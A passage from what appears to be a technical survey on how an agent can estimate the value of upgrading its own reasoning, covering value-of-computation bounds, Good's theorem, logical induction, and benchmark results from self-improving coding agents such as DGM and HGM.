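A lower bound is harder to find, because the value of an upgrade is a difference between two versions of the agent. Suppose an agent faces the 0.7 problem repeatedly, and each simulation it runs lowers its utility by 0.01. An upgrade would replace the simulations with an exact analysis of the unknown option. The analysis improves the expected outcome by 0.045 but lowers utility by 0.04, for a net gain of 0.005 per decision. A myopic agent thinks its old simulations are worth nothing, so it values the upgrade at the full 0.005. But an agent that plans further ahead already gains 0.0067 per decision from those simulations, so the upgrade would leave it slightly worse off even if installing it used no resources.

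To get a lower bound on the value of an upgrade, the agent should use the myopic estimate only for its upgraded self and take its present performance from its own record. Using the estimate for both is a mistake, because subtracting one underestimate from another may not give an underestimate.

Short lookahead also undervalues upgrades whose benefits come only after further steps. Suppose an agent can spend 5 units on a tool for testing code, which does not improve its answers. It can also spend 10 units on rewriting its program, which returns 30 if the rewrite works. The probability that it works is 20 percent without the tool and 80 percent with it. Considered separately, the tool loses 5 and the rewrite loses 4 on average, so a myopic agent chooses neither. If the agent gets the tool and then attempts the rewrite, it gains 9 on average.

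### When the bounds fail

The lower bound depends on a calibrated model, meaning one whose estimates equal, on average, the quantities they estimate. The earlier agent that lost 0.05 on a simulation it had valued at 0.033 used the myopic estimate correctly, but its prior was wrong, so the estimate was above the true value.

Both bounds can change a lot with the prior. In the 0.7 problem, the uniform prior gives a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.045 before cost. With the two other priors from the earlier example, the agent that is surer of an average frequency has a ceiling of 0.023. The agent that expects frequencies near 0 or 1 has a ceiling of 0.072 and a floor of 0.025, which is higher than the first agent's ceiling.

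An agent that hasn't tried an upgrade has no record that could correct its prior about it. Callaway and colleagues say their method is limited because it assumes an exact model of the agent's computational architecture, but an upgrade may change that architecture.

The upper bound has a different weakness, because the value of perfect information is calculated for a fixed list of options. If a better program finds a third option that succeeds with a frequency of 0.9, the agent gains 0.2 per decision, more than four times the calculated maximum of 0.045. The bound can also fail if the agent's hypotheses leave out the truth. Suppose the agent is certain that the unknown option succeeds with a frequency of either 0.3 or 0.6. Neither beats 0.7, so it calculates that perfect information is worth nothing. If the true frequency is 0.9, an upgrade that lets the agent consider this possibility could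 also gain it 0.2 per decision.

The upper bound of 0.77 per problem in Horvitz and Breese's model is more robust, because it depends on the value of a right answer, whichever action that answer recommends. But it too fails if the upgrade lets the agent take on problems it would otherwise have to skip, because the sum doesn't include them.

### How much short lookahead loses in practice

Russell and Wefald's Othello program is good evidence that a myopic estimate of the value of computation can be better than none. But its opponent, alpha-beta search, doesn't make such an estimate, so the match couldn't show how much a less myopic one would have helped.

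Callaway and colleagues measured this on problems small enough to solve exactly. In one set, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown frequencies and could run up to 24 simulations first. Averaged over many penalties per simulation, the best possible policy scored 0.660 and the myopic policy 0.60. An agent that chose without simulating would expect 0.5, so the myopic policy achieved just over 60 percent of the gain available from simulating. Their learned policy scored 0.654, or about 96 percent of that gain. Always using the full allowance of simulations scored 0.20, much worse than running none.

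The learned policy did so well partly because it used the two bounds. It estimated the value of a computation as a weighted average of the myopic value, the value of perfect information, and the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation bears on, minus a multiple of the cost. A general-purpose deep learning method that didn't use these quantities scored 0.58, below even the myopic policy, although it had more than five times as much training.

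The weights also show when the myopic estimate is reliable. In their yes-or-no prediction task, Callaway and colleagues calculated the true value of each computation and fitted it with a weighted sum of the two bounds and the cost. When a computation cost 0.1, the myopic estimate matched the true value exactly. When it cost 0.001, the best fit put a weight of 0.76 on perfect information and 0.46 on the myopic value, and it subtracted 4.5 times the cost because more computations usually followed. Short lookahead therefore does the most harm when the cost of further computation is low. When the agent had to plan a sequence of two to six moves, the learned policy averaged 0.392 per move and the myopic policy 0.307, and the gap widened as the sequences got longer.

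Hay and colleagues found a related limit in a problem with 25 options. As the penalty for each simulation fell, the myopic policy soon stopped improving, because it reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice. A faster processor that lowers this penalty is therefore worth much less to an agent whose stopping rule can't use the extra simulations.

Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy did much better on the same problem. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern one option. Its estimates are at least as high as the myopic ones but never exceed the true values, so they give a tighter lower bound. An agent could evaluate upgrades similarly, by considering many successive improvements along one line but not every combination of improvements.

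### An agent's own score and its descendants' scores

Some recent coding agents improve by editing their own code. Each consists of a language model and a surrounding program that lets the model read files, change them and run commands. Each edit to that program produces a new version, and any version can be edited again, so the versions form a tree. With a limited budget, the system must choose which version to edit next.

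*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, DGM, which tends to build on versions that do well on coding tests. This design relies on the argument that editing one's own code is a coding task, so better test results also indicate a greater capacity for self-improvement. If that were right, a version's present score would be a good guide to the value of the versions later built from it, and short lookahead would do little harm.

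Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this. They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. The value they assign to a version a, called clade-metaproductivity (CMP), is the expected performance of the best member of its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over the final clade of a,

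where U(a′) is the share of tasks that version a′ solves. The formula assumes that the system can identify the best version at the end. Since a clade includes its ancestor, a version's true performance is then a floor on its CMP, just as the value of stopping after one computation is a floor on the value of continuing. For a version that solves 40 percent of the tasks, the floor is 40 percent and the ceiling is 100 percent.

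Their system, HGM, estimates CMP as the share of tests passed across the whole clade. Suppose version A passes six of ten tests and its two children pass four of ten each, while version B passes five of ten and its two children pass seven of ten each. A has the higher score, but its clade passes 47 percent of its tests while B's passes 63 percent, so HGM is more likely to build on B. The choice is partly random, which gives versions with few test results a chance of being chosen.

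To see which estimate predicts better, Wang and colleagues ran HGM, DGM and an earlier system called SICA, which always builds on its highest-scoring version. They compared each version's estimate with the highest average score that any of its descendants reached. The tests were 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real faults in open-source software, and programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark. The weighted correlations give more weight to versions whose estimates draw on more test results.

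| Estimate | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Results of the clade (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A version's own score is thus informative but weak. The comparison with HGM is less clear, because each row comes from the tree that the row's own system had grown. To avoid using the answer to make the prediction, Wang and colleagues left out a version's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, but HGM's estimate still used the results of other descendants. A new version has no descendants, so HGM can only use the version's own score. An agent considering an untried upgrade is in the same position.

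HGM's estimate is also better suited to ranking versions than to deciding whether an upgrade is worthwhile. It uses a pooled success rate, which is an average, to estimate CMP, which is an expected maximum. If three versions in a clade have been tested equally often and pass 30, 30 and 60 percent of their tests, the pooled rate is 40 percent, although the best version passes 60 percent. HGM reduces this gap by testing promising versions more often, but the pooled rate still doesn't estimate how much the agent would gain.

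Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent knowing the true CMP of every version could do exactly what a Gödel machine would do, which is to accept only changes to itself that it can prove beneficial. In their proof, the machine keeps either the current version or its newest child at each step, and builds on the one it keeps. Discarded versions never return, so a version's CMP equals the expected final result of choosing it, and the machine keeps the version with the higher CMP.

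The theorem needs strong assumptions. Only the final agent's performance counts, and a test has the same expected result whenever the agent takes it. The machine fully knows its utility function and how many edits it has left. Every edit uses exactly one unit of the budget, and proofs use none. These last two assumptions leave out the resources used by thinking, which a value of computation has to weigh against the benefits. The theorem identifies the true CMP, which already includes the results of all later edits, as the right quantity to estimate, but it gives no way to find or bound it.

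HGM did somewhat better than its rivals. All three started at 40 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and had up to 800 tests each. HGM reached 56.7 percent, DGM 53.3 and SICA 50.0, although SICA got stuck after 360 tests. HGM's lead over DGM was two tasks. HGM also used less than half as much processor time as DGM, but Wang and colleagues attribute this at least partly to running edits and tests in parallel, so it is little evidence of the quality of the estimates. A longer HGM run on all 500 tasks raised performance from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the resulting agent solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its ancestor.

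### Later results

Work on a different task supports the claim that present scores are a poor guide. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) followed language-model agents that developed new algorithms for training language models. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that eventually had the strongest descendant did not have the highest score when the system chose it. Among 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the stronger best descendant in 26, so the score predicted no better than chance. However, the system had chosen to build on all of these parents, and the score may still have been useful for rejecting worse candidates.

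Newer systems still use present scores. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a system that improves the programs used to train models. The system favours parents with high scores but divides each parent's weight by one plus its number of children. Of two parents with equal scores, one with no children is four times as likely to be chosen as one with three. The system also keeps children that score below their parents, so a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better program later.

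*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tested a predictor that scores a change to an agent's code before the changed agent runs. This is closer to valuing an untried upgrade. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of short programming problems, the predictor's final choice did about as well as that of a selection rule named after HGM. But that rule used only each version's own test results, not those of its descendants, so the experiment didn't test pooling results across a clade.

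*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing what to build on but changes how the agent edits itself. In HGM, the agent looks at one failed attempt at one task. In the new system, it can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt with that of a version from another branch. Both systems started from the same agent and were limited to 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, HGM raised the agent's score from 50.8 to 77.9 percent, and the new system raised it to 93.2 percent. How much a version's descendants achieve therefore depends heavily on how the agent makes later edits, so an estimate of CMP under one editing method may be far too low under another. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few independent runs.

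They also tested the agents from the Polyglot runs on other benchmarks, without further edits. HGM's agent had gained 27.1 percentage points on Polyglot, but on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which involve larger and harder software projects, it solved 13.3 percent, down from 16.7 percent before any edits. The new system's agent rose to 26.7 percent on the same tasks. The drop for HGM's agent may be partly chance, but it shows how an agent that treats its test gain as a lower bound can mistake a loss for an improvement when later problems differ from the tests.

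## How can an agent value reasoning that it cannot yet carry out?

An agent can't work out in advance what an upgraded version of itself would conclude, but it may be able to predict how well that version would do. It needs only this prediction to decide whether to upgrade, and it can base the prediction on the results of earlier upgrades or on knowledge of how the upgraded reasoner works. If the prediction is too optimistic, the upgrade can make the agent's decisions worse even when upgrading uses no resources.

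### Why the agent can't simulate its upgraded self

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from an agent that can only approximate the best decision because its computing resources are limited. More resources would make its approximations more accurate, so it has a reason to acquire them. But to find out how much they would help, it would have to compute what it would compute with greater resources, using only the resources it has now.

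Suppose the agent is considering a processor 100 times as fast as its own. It could run the faster agent's reasoning on its present processor, but one minute of that reasoning would take 100 minutes. Hibbard points out that the environment would keep changing in the meantime. If the agent did have 100 minutes, it would have the faster agent's answer by the end and would no longer need the upgrade for that decision.

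Ordinary planning doesn't avoid the problem. A planning agent values an action by looking ahead:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), with v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha).

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, o is an observation that might follow, u is utility, γ is a discount on later utility, and ρ is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigns to each observation. The agent uses the same ρ at every future step, so the calculation cannot represent a future self that predicts better than the present one.

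In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proves a related result about an agent with enough computing power to do this calculation exactly. If the agent changes its method of choosing actions only for a strict improvement, it never changes the method, because by its own model it already chooses as well as possible. A better program is worth nothing to it, just as calculating a digit of π is worth nothing to an agent that already knows every logical truth. Hibbard concludes that an agent can't judge a better predictive model by looking forward with the old one, and has to look back at its record instead.

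### Learning the value of an upgrade from the record

Hibbard's solution is to give the agent a self-model, a model learned from its own record that predicts how well it will do under given conditions. The agent first goes back over its past actions and calculates how much utility followed each one. For the action at step i, seen from the present step t, this is

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

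The divisor corrects for the fact that recent actions have shorter records. If γ is 0.9, a steady utility of 0.4 per step gives a value of 4, whether the record covers five steps or fifty.

The agent then adds these values to its history, as if they were further observations. It searches for a program that explains the whole extended history well, preferring short programs. This program predicts how much value will follow an action in a given situation. The agent applies it to each available action, including buying new hardware, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It never simulates its improved self or looks beyond the next action, so it does not need to assume what form it will have later.

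In an email that Hibbard (2015) quoted, Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the example of an agent whose average score has risen significantly after every hardware upgrade. The agent's model of the world may be far too limited to simulate the real world, which contains the agent itself. But the model can still capture the relationship between hardware and score, and so predict a higher score after the next upgrade.

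Hibbard's example is chess. A 2013 study by Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a program's search depth (how many moves ahead it looks) and its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength). A programmer can use this relationship to predict the rating of a deeper-searching program before building it, without knowing any of the moves it will make.

A short record can lead the agent to undervalue an upgrade. Suppose it earns a utility of 0.4 per step for five steps, buys a processor in the sixth, which reduces that step's utility to 0.1, and then earns 0.6 per step for four more steps. With γ at 0.9, the formula values the purchase at 4.78, compared with 4 for carrying on without it. If the higher utility lasts, the purchase is worth 5.5. The estimate is too low because the record includes the whole price but only four steps of benefit.

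In the record, the action just before the purchase also has a value of 4.61, although it had nothing to do with the improvement. The agent can hardly tell from a single purchase whether the processor, the earlier action or a change in the world raised its utility. To separate these causes, it needs several upgrades at different times and in different conditions.

### How far the record reaches

Hibbard proposes to supply this experience deliberately. His agent goes through three stages. In the first, it only observes while safe substitutes act in its place. In the second, its designers force various self-improvements on it so that it learns how they affect its results. It chooses upgrades for itself only in the third stage. Forcing the upgrades also helps because an agent that upgraded only in good conditions might credit the upgrades with the effect of those conditions. But it means trying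 upgrades before anyone knows whether they are worthwhile, which is reasonable for small, reversible changes but much less so for a large, permanent one.

Even a long record of past upgrades has to be extrapolated, and the record alone doesn't settle which extrapolation is right. Suppose an agent has doubled its processor speed four times, and its score rose from 50 to 58, 65, 71 and 76. If it expects the next doubling to bring the average of the past gains, it will predict a gain of 6.5 points. If it expects each gain to keep being one point smaller than the last, it will predict 4. If the upgrade has to gain 5 points to break even, it is worthwhile only under the first forecast.

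Both forecasts also assume that the next upgrade is another doubling. If it is a new algorithm, or a set of hypotheses the agent does not yet hold, the four doublings are weak evidence about it. The agent could compare the upgrade with past changes of algorithm, but it has to judge which cases are similar enough, and a poor choice will bias the forecast.

The value of an upgrade may also depend on what other agents do. In Hibbard's experiments, programs played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each program used a lookup table to learn its opponent's habits, and its table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually got all the memory and the other could never recover. Extra memory here may be worth a great deal to an agent with a slight lead and almost nothing to one far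 behind, a difference that a self-model trained on evenly matched games would not capture.

Hibbard's framework is therefore best seen as a way to forecast from experience of upgrades. His equations require a search over programs that no real agent could complete, and he says any implementation must approximate them.

### Predicting the result without predicting the decisions

An agent can predict how well a better reasoner will do without being able to predict what that reasoner will decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that his usual extrapolation broke down when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's online article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's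 moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do this, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the outcome of a game better than the moves.

The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. The observer should conclude that a surprising move is probably good if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

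An agent will undervalue an upgrade if it treats its successor's choices as unrelated to which options are best. Suppose one of ten boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent has no idea which. A successor with a better program would pick the right box 90 percent of the time, so its choice is worth 0.9. But the agent gives each box a 10 percent chance of being the successor's choice and estimates that each box is worth 0.1. If it multiplies each box's chance of being chosen by its estimated worth and adds the results, it values the successor's choice at 0.1, no better than a guess. This calculation ignores the successor's ability to find the prize.

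The same point applies to the formula for the value of computation, since the agent needs to know how good the chosen action is likely to be, but not which action it is. Yudkowsky's article treats an agent deciding whether to think for another minute the same way, so the distinction isn't limited to upgrades.

The agent still needs some reason for the 90 percent figure. It may have a record of how similar programs did on similar problems. It may also understand the new program's method, as Deep Blue's programmers understood how it searched through possible continuations. Some researchers have looked for ways to prove that a successor will choose well, but the agent can estimate an upgrade's value without a proof. If a problem is so simple that the agent already knows the best choice, as in noughts and crosses, it can predict what the successor will decide, but the successor can't decide any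 better than the agent would.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as judged by the agent before it gets the information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies two forerunners: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose an agent must choose one of several actions A, and can first observe which of several results e occurs. Good's theorem is

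Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(A | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(A | e),

where the maximum is over the actions. On the left, the agent picks the best action separately for each result. On the right, it picks one action for all of them. The left side can't be lower, because the agent could always pick the same action whatever it observed. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax system in each state. By its own measure, it can do at least as well as with one national system, since it could still use that system everywhere. As with a single simulation, there is a gain only if some possible result would change the agent's choice.

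*The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms, 1990) sets out the theorem's conditions. First, observing must not change the facts that matter or the actions available. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later. He lights it to check that it is dry, so he can no longer use it when it is needed. Second, the agent must be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly after the observation and then choose the best action. This second condition would fail for someone whose captor is about to put a worm in their brain that makes them believe the opposite of whatever they observe.

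An upgrade puts this last condition in doubt. An agent that gets free evidence can usually assume that it will handle the evidence as competently as before. It can't assume this when it upgrades, because the new program may replace the part of the agent that revises beliefs and chooses actions.

Skyrms also extends the theorem to cases in which the agent makes no observation and just thinks about a subject. The agent need not know what it might learn or how its beliefs will change. It needs only to trust its later probabilities, in the sense that

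P(q | later probabilities are p\*) = p\*(q).

If the agent learned that it would later give the statement q a probability of 0.9, it would give q that probability now. When this holds for every statement that matters and every set of later probabilities, the agent expects thinking that uses no time or other resources to do no harm. An upgrade decision needs this form of the theorem because the agent doesn't know how the upgraded reasoner will reach its beliefs.

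### A successor that trusts a weak signal

A small example shows what happens when this trust is misplaced. An agent must choose between a safe option worth 0.6 and a risky one that is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance. Without an upgrade, it takes the safe option. A free upgrade would add a method of analysis that gives a favourable or unfavourable signal about the risky option. The signal is correct with probability q, whether that option is worth 1 or 0.

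The successor takes the risky option if the signal is favourable and the safe one otherwise. A favourable signal comes half the time, and the risky option is then worth q on average. The successor's expected payoff is therefore

½ × q + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.5q.

If q is 0.9, this comes to 0.75, so the upgrade gains 0.15 per decision. If the successor believes that q is 0.9 but q is really 0.55, the successor gets 0.575, which is 0.025 less than the 0.6 the agent gets without the upgrade. Over 200 decisions, upgrading loses 5 units compared with not upgrading, even though the upgrade is free.

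This is consistent with Good's theorem. A successor that knew the signal's true accuracy would ignore the signal and take the safe option whenever q was below 0.6, so it would average at least 0.6. The harm comes from the successor's overconfidence. After a favourable signal, it gives the risky option a 0.9 chance of being good when the real chance is 0.55, which violates Skyrms's condition.

The successor's beliefs are still right on average. It gives the risky option a 0.9 probability of success half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages to 0.5, the correct overall frequency. An agent that checked only whether these probabilities were too high or too low on average would find nothing wrong. The agent has to check whether the risky option succeeds about 90 percent of the time when the successor assigns it 0.9.

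The agent can allow for its doubts by treating q as uncertain. If it assigns probability p to an accuracy of 0.9 and probability 1 − p to an accuracy of 0.55, it should expect the successor to get 0.575 + 0.175p. A free upgrade is worthwhile if p is above about 0.14. If the upgrade uses resources worth 0.05 per decision, p must be above about 0.43. The agent may reasonably accept a free upgrade that will probably be slightly harmful, because the possible gain is six times the possible loss.

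Sometimes an agent has no exact value for p and can say only that q lies between 0.55 and 0.9. The upgrade's value then ranges from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of 0.15. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities, under the plausible theories of how such agents decide. An agent that knows little about an upgrade may therefore be unable to appeal to the theorem.

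### Other ways for better information to do harm

A reasoner can also go wrong because it can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who looks at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so they now give "even" a probability of two thirds, although the true position is odd. Likewise, if the hand is at an even number, they give "odd" a probability of two thirds.

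Now suppose they can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, or the same amount for a bet that returns a dollar if it is odd. Before they look, each bet has a 50 percent chance of winning, so they should decline both. After looking, they will always buy the one that loses. They can work this out beforehand, so they should refuse to look, even though looking is free. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this. If it can, Good's theorem needs the further assumption that the agent can always tell what evidence it has received.

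The value of an upgrade can also depend on what other people expect the agent to do. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would pick without evidence about either, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone then offers the person a note, 90 percent reliable, that names the box with the dollar. The person is certain to get the dollar without the note, but if they read it they will follow it, and so should expect only 90 cents. Schwarz's example comes from the theory of rational choice, but an upgrade could have the same effect when others have adapted to the way an agent now decides. A customer who has learned how a program interprets ambiguous requests may get worse results from a more sophisticated version.

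Such cases are rarer than plain overconfidence, but they still give the agent a reason to check the results of actual upgrades where it can, instead of assuming that better information must help.

### What logical induction guarantees

Good's theorem and Skyrms's extension assume an agent that trusts its later beliefs, but they don't establish whether it should. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that learns to trust its later beliefs. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign about a 10 percent probability to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

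Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 0.5 will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A reasoner that kept making the same recognizable mistake would not qualify, because some trader would exploit the mistake forever.

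Two of the resulting properties concern later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the first, which is that a logical inductor does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction. The overconfident successor would also meet this standard, since its errors cancel out. The second property, self-trust, is closer to Skyrms's condition. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 95 percent, it gives the statement at least about 95 percent now. In the formal version, the reasoner can refer to its later probabilities only with limited precision.

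The self-trust theorem shows that a computable reasoner can come to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. But it describes only how a reasoner regards later stages of the same process. A faster processor lets the reasoner reach those stages sooner, so the theorem is somewhat relevant to that kind of upgrade. A rewritten program may be a different process, which the theorem would not cover.

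The guarantees also hold only in the limit, and convergence may be very slow. The criterion rules out unlimited profits for a trader, which leaves room for large errors as long as the trader's total profit from them is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. So the criterion alone implies nothing about how good the inductor's beliefs are on any particular day.

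An agent whose estimates become accurate in the long run can still make a bad early upgrade. Suppose it always expects a signal accuracy of 0.9. It is too optimistic by 0.35 on the first upgrade, by half as much on the second, by a third as much on the third, and so on, so its error approaches zero. On the first upgrade, the true accuracy is 0.55, and the successor does worse than the safe option. On the second, the true accuracy is 0.725, and the successor does better. If the first upgrade overwrites the old program and the agent can't undo it, the agent may never benefit from its improving judgment.

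Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions or "think about what to think about". Logical induction therefore supports the idea that an agent can be justified in trusting its later reasoning, but gives no figure for how much to trust a particular upgrade now.

### Scoring changes to code before running them

To estimate an upgrade's value, an agent needs evidence about similar upgrades. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a 2026 study that scored changes to an agent's code in advance, tested how much a simple predictor can learn from a modest record of such changes. The agent was a language model with a set of instructions and a program that wrote a solution, tested it and tried once more if it failed. Each upgrade was an edit to the instructions or the program.

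At the start of each run, the language model proposed 96 edits, and the researchers measured how many of 16 programming problems each edited agent solved, averaged over four attempts. They then fitted a formula that predicted this solve rate as a weighted sum of the agent's score before the edit and eight numbers summarizing the edit's text. The weights stayed fixed for the next 24 steps. In each step, the model proposed eight edits and the system ran only the one with the highest predicted solve rate. The researchers made 12 runs with each of two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on each of two sets of problems.

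To check the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to three quarters of the 96 edits and predicted the solve rates for the rest. They compared the predicted and measured rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 across the four settings, so the predictions were better than chance but weak. Part of the disagreement must come from the measurements, since 16 problems give only a rough estimate of an agent's ability, so the predictions may correlate somewhat better with the edited agents' true ability.

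Even a weak predictor can help when there are several edits to choose from. The first of the 24 steps gives the clearest test, because all eight edits started from the same agent and the formula could distinguish them only by their text. The table shows the percentage of separate, unused problems that the agents solved with the edit that had the highest predicted score and with the edit that happened to come first.

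| Language model and problems | Original agent | First edit proposed | Edit with highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 22.2 | 25.2 |

An edit chosen without the formula left the agent's score about the same, while an edit chosen with it raised the score by 1.1 to 3.2 points over the original. Scores varied by 2 to 4 points from run to run, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

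After all 24 steps, the advantage was less certain. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the formula led to an agent that solved 87.0 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for a version that used only the agent's score before the edit. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.65 to 5.01 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 1.25 points, and the interval included zero. On Polyglot, a harder set, the formula led by about 5 points with both models, but the study gives no intervals.

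Every method could use the same number of test attempts, 8,496 on HumanEval+ and 9,280 on Polyglot. The formula's method used more than four fifths of them to gather the experience behind these predictions, by testing the 96 practice edits and the agents they started from. This is much like Hibbard's second stage, in which an agent goes through many upgrades to learn their value. Learning this way made sense here because each edit was small and the system could discard the bad ones.

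The researchers fitted a new formula for each run and tested it on the same language model and problems they had used to fit it. Their results therefore support predictions about further edits of a similar kind, but do not show how well the formula would work with a new language model or a much larger change. They also reported how well the formula ranked edits, but not how close its predicted scores were to the measured ones, so the formula, like HGM's estimate, is better suited to choosing among edits than to deciding whether one is worth making.

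## When is a richer set of hypotheses worth its price?

A richer set of hypotheses is worth adding if the agent expects the improvement in its later predictions to outweigh the extra computation. Evidence that the present hypotheses are wrong is not enough to justify adding it, because the agent may have few predictions left to make, or a repair that takes less computation may work nearly as well. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small prediction task in which they could calculate the right decision and compare it with what neural networks do.

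### Thresholds and intervals

A learner receives inputs numbered from 1 to 16 and predicts whether each has the label 0 or 1. At first it considers only threshold rules, which give the label 1 to every input at or above some number and 0 to the rest. It can spend extra computation to consider interval rules as well, which give the label 1 only to inputs between a lower and an upper limit. Noise flips each label with probability 0.08, so an unexpected label doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong.

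The learner isn't told which of four kinds of episode it is in. In 40 percent of episodes, a single threshold rule holds and every departure from it is noise. In 20 percent, one or two inputs are lasting exceptions to the threshold, and in 15 percent the threshold moves partway through. In the remaining 25 percent, an interval rule holds, which looks just like a threshold until inputs above the interval's upper end appear.

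The learner can take one of four actions before it predicts:

| Action | Effect | Usual price |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keep using threshold rules | 0 |
| Patch | Predict one troublesome input from its own past labels | 0.5 |
| Expand | Consider every kind of rule in the task, including intervals, from now on | 4 |
| Wait | See the next label before choosing | 0.1 |

The learner's score for each prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the total, and 0.5 adds −0.69. Scores and prices are both measured in nats, so the learner can subtract the prices directly from its score.

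The task has only 7,352 possible cases, made up of thresholds, moving thresholds, thresholds with exceptions, and intervals, so it can be solved by listing them all. Li and colleagues' reference policy calculates the probability of each case from the labels so far and takes the action with the highest expected score after subtracting prices. This solution is exact when the learner makes a single choice. When the learner can act at every step, the policy looks only two steps ahead and estimates the rest, but it came very close to the best possible score in episodes short enough to solve completely.

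### The one-step condition

The simplest version of the decision compares expanding now with never expanding. Let H be the horizon, here the number of predictions left, and p the probability that the learner needs the richer family of rules. Let D be the loss per prediction from staying when the learner needs the richer family, and d the loss per prediction from expanding when it doesn't. Expanding saves HD if the learner needs the family. Otherwise it loses Hd, because the learner gives some probability to rules that are false. The learner should therefore expand if

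H[pD − (1 − p)d] > c,

where c is the price. Solving for p gives

p > (c/H + d) / (D + d).

The price matters only through c/H, which Li and colleagues call the amortized price. It is the price spread over the remaining predictions.

Suppose D is 0.5, d is 0.1 and the price is 4. Then p must exceed 0.83 if 10 predictions remain, 0.50 if 20 remain, and 0.33 if 40 remain. With 8 or fewer predictions left, no probability is high enough. A learner that is 90 percent sure it needs the richer family should not expand with 5 predictions left, because it would gain only 2.2, which is less than the price. A learner that is only 40 percent sure should expand with 40 left, because it would gain 5.6. The horizon has the same effect here as it had on the lifetime returns to faster reasoning.

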